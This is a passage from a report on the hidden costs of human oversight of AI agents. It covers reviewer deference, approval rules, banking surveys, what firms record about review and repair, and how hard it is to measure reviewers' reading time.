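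Anthropic opposes rules that would make people approve every action, arguing that they add friction and may not improve safety. It has a commercial interest in avoiding such rules, but its experiment with paid testers supports the argument. A rule that required reviewers to catch a measured share of planted problems would be harder to satisfy by clicking "approve" out of habit.

Some open-source projects have set their own minimum requirements for human oversight. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study that found AI policies in 118 of 1,000 popular code repositories, and 74% of those policies required human involvement.

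### What firms record

In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall, who teaches at the George Washington University School of Business, gives the example of an agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them. These figures are illustrative, not measurements from a bank. Hall argues that a firm may advertise the three minutes and leave out the hours of checking. He also expects firms to remove human reviewers over time, because paying for both agents and people costs more than paying for agents alone.

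Pressure to work quickly can have a similar effect even without job cuts. In a Wolters Kluwer survey of 230 US bank professionals, reported by American Banker, 34% named reviewers' deference to AI as the greatest human risk to their safety arrangements, and 27% named misaligned incentives. A Wolters Kluwer consultant connected the two, saying that staff whose employer rewards speed will probably defer to the AI. Some developers whom Newman and colleagues interviewed described such incentives. One had to merge three pull requests a week, and another said that managers did not allow for review time in their expectations.

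Set against the costs from the start of this report, the available records are uneven:

| Cost | What firms record | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks | The bill for the software | How much of a combined bill pays for checking |
| Permissions | The rules themselves | Hours spent writing and revising them |
| Routine review | Approvals, comments and waiting times | Minutes of actual reading |
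| False alarms | Findings that people mark as wrong | Time spent dismissing them |
| Standby | Staff on duty | How much of their time agents take up |
| Repair | Reversed changes and incidents | Hours of repair work |
| Losses to outsiders | Complaints and claims | Harm that nobody reports or traces to an agent |
| Skills | Training hours | How well people work without the agent |

Waymo is a partial exception on standby, because it has published how many assistants it keeps on duty but not how often its cars need them. SNAP is an exception on losses, because its auditors look for underpaid households as well as overpaid ones. The Polish colonoscopy study comes closest to measuring the effect on skills, but a hospital would not normally collect those figures for its accounts.

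Better records of why agents fail could change which repair tools a firm buys. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough to fix 35 of the 95 failed runs. In most of the others, the agent would have resumed with the same faulty plan or instructions. A company that counted incidents but not their causes might buy a rollback system that addressed about a third of the incidents.

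Firms already hold a lot of data about their developers, but the time reviewers spend reading code is harder to capture. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) describes research by the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton that uses 445 million work events from 655 firms, including code activity and calendar entries. In such data, an approval without comment can look the same whether the reviewer spent ten seconds or ten minutes on the code.
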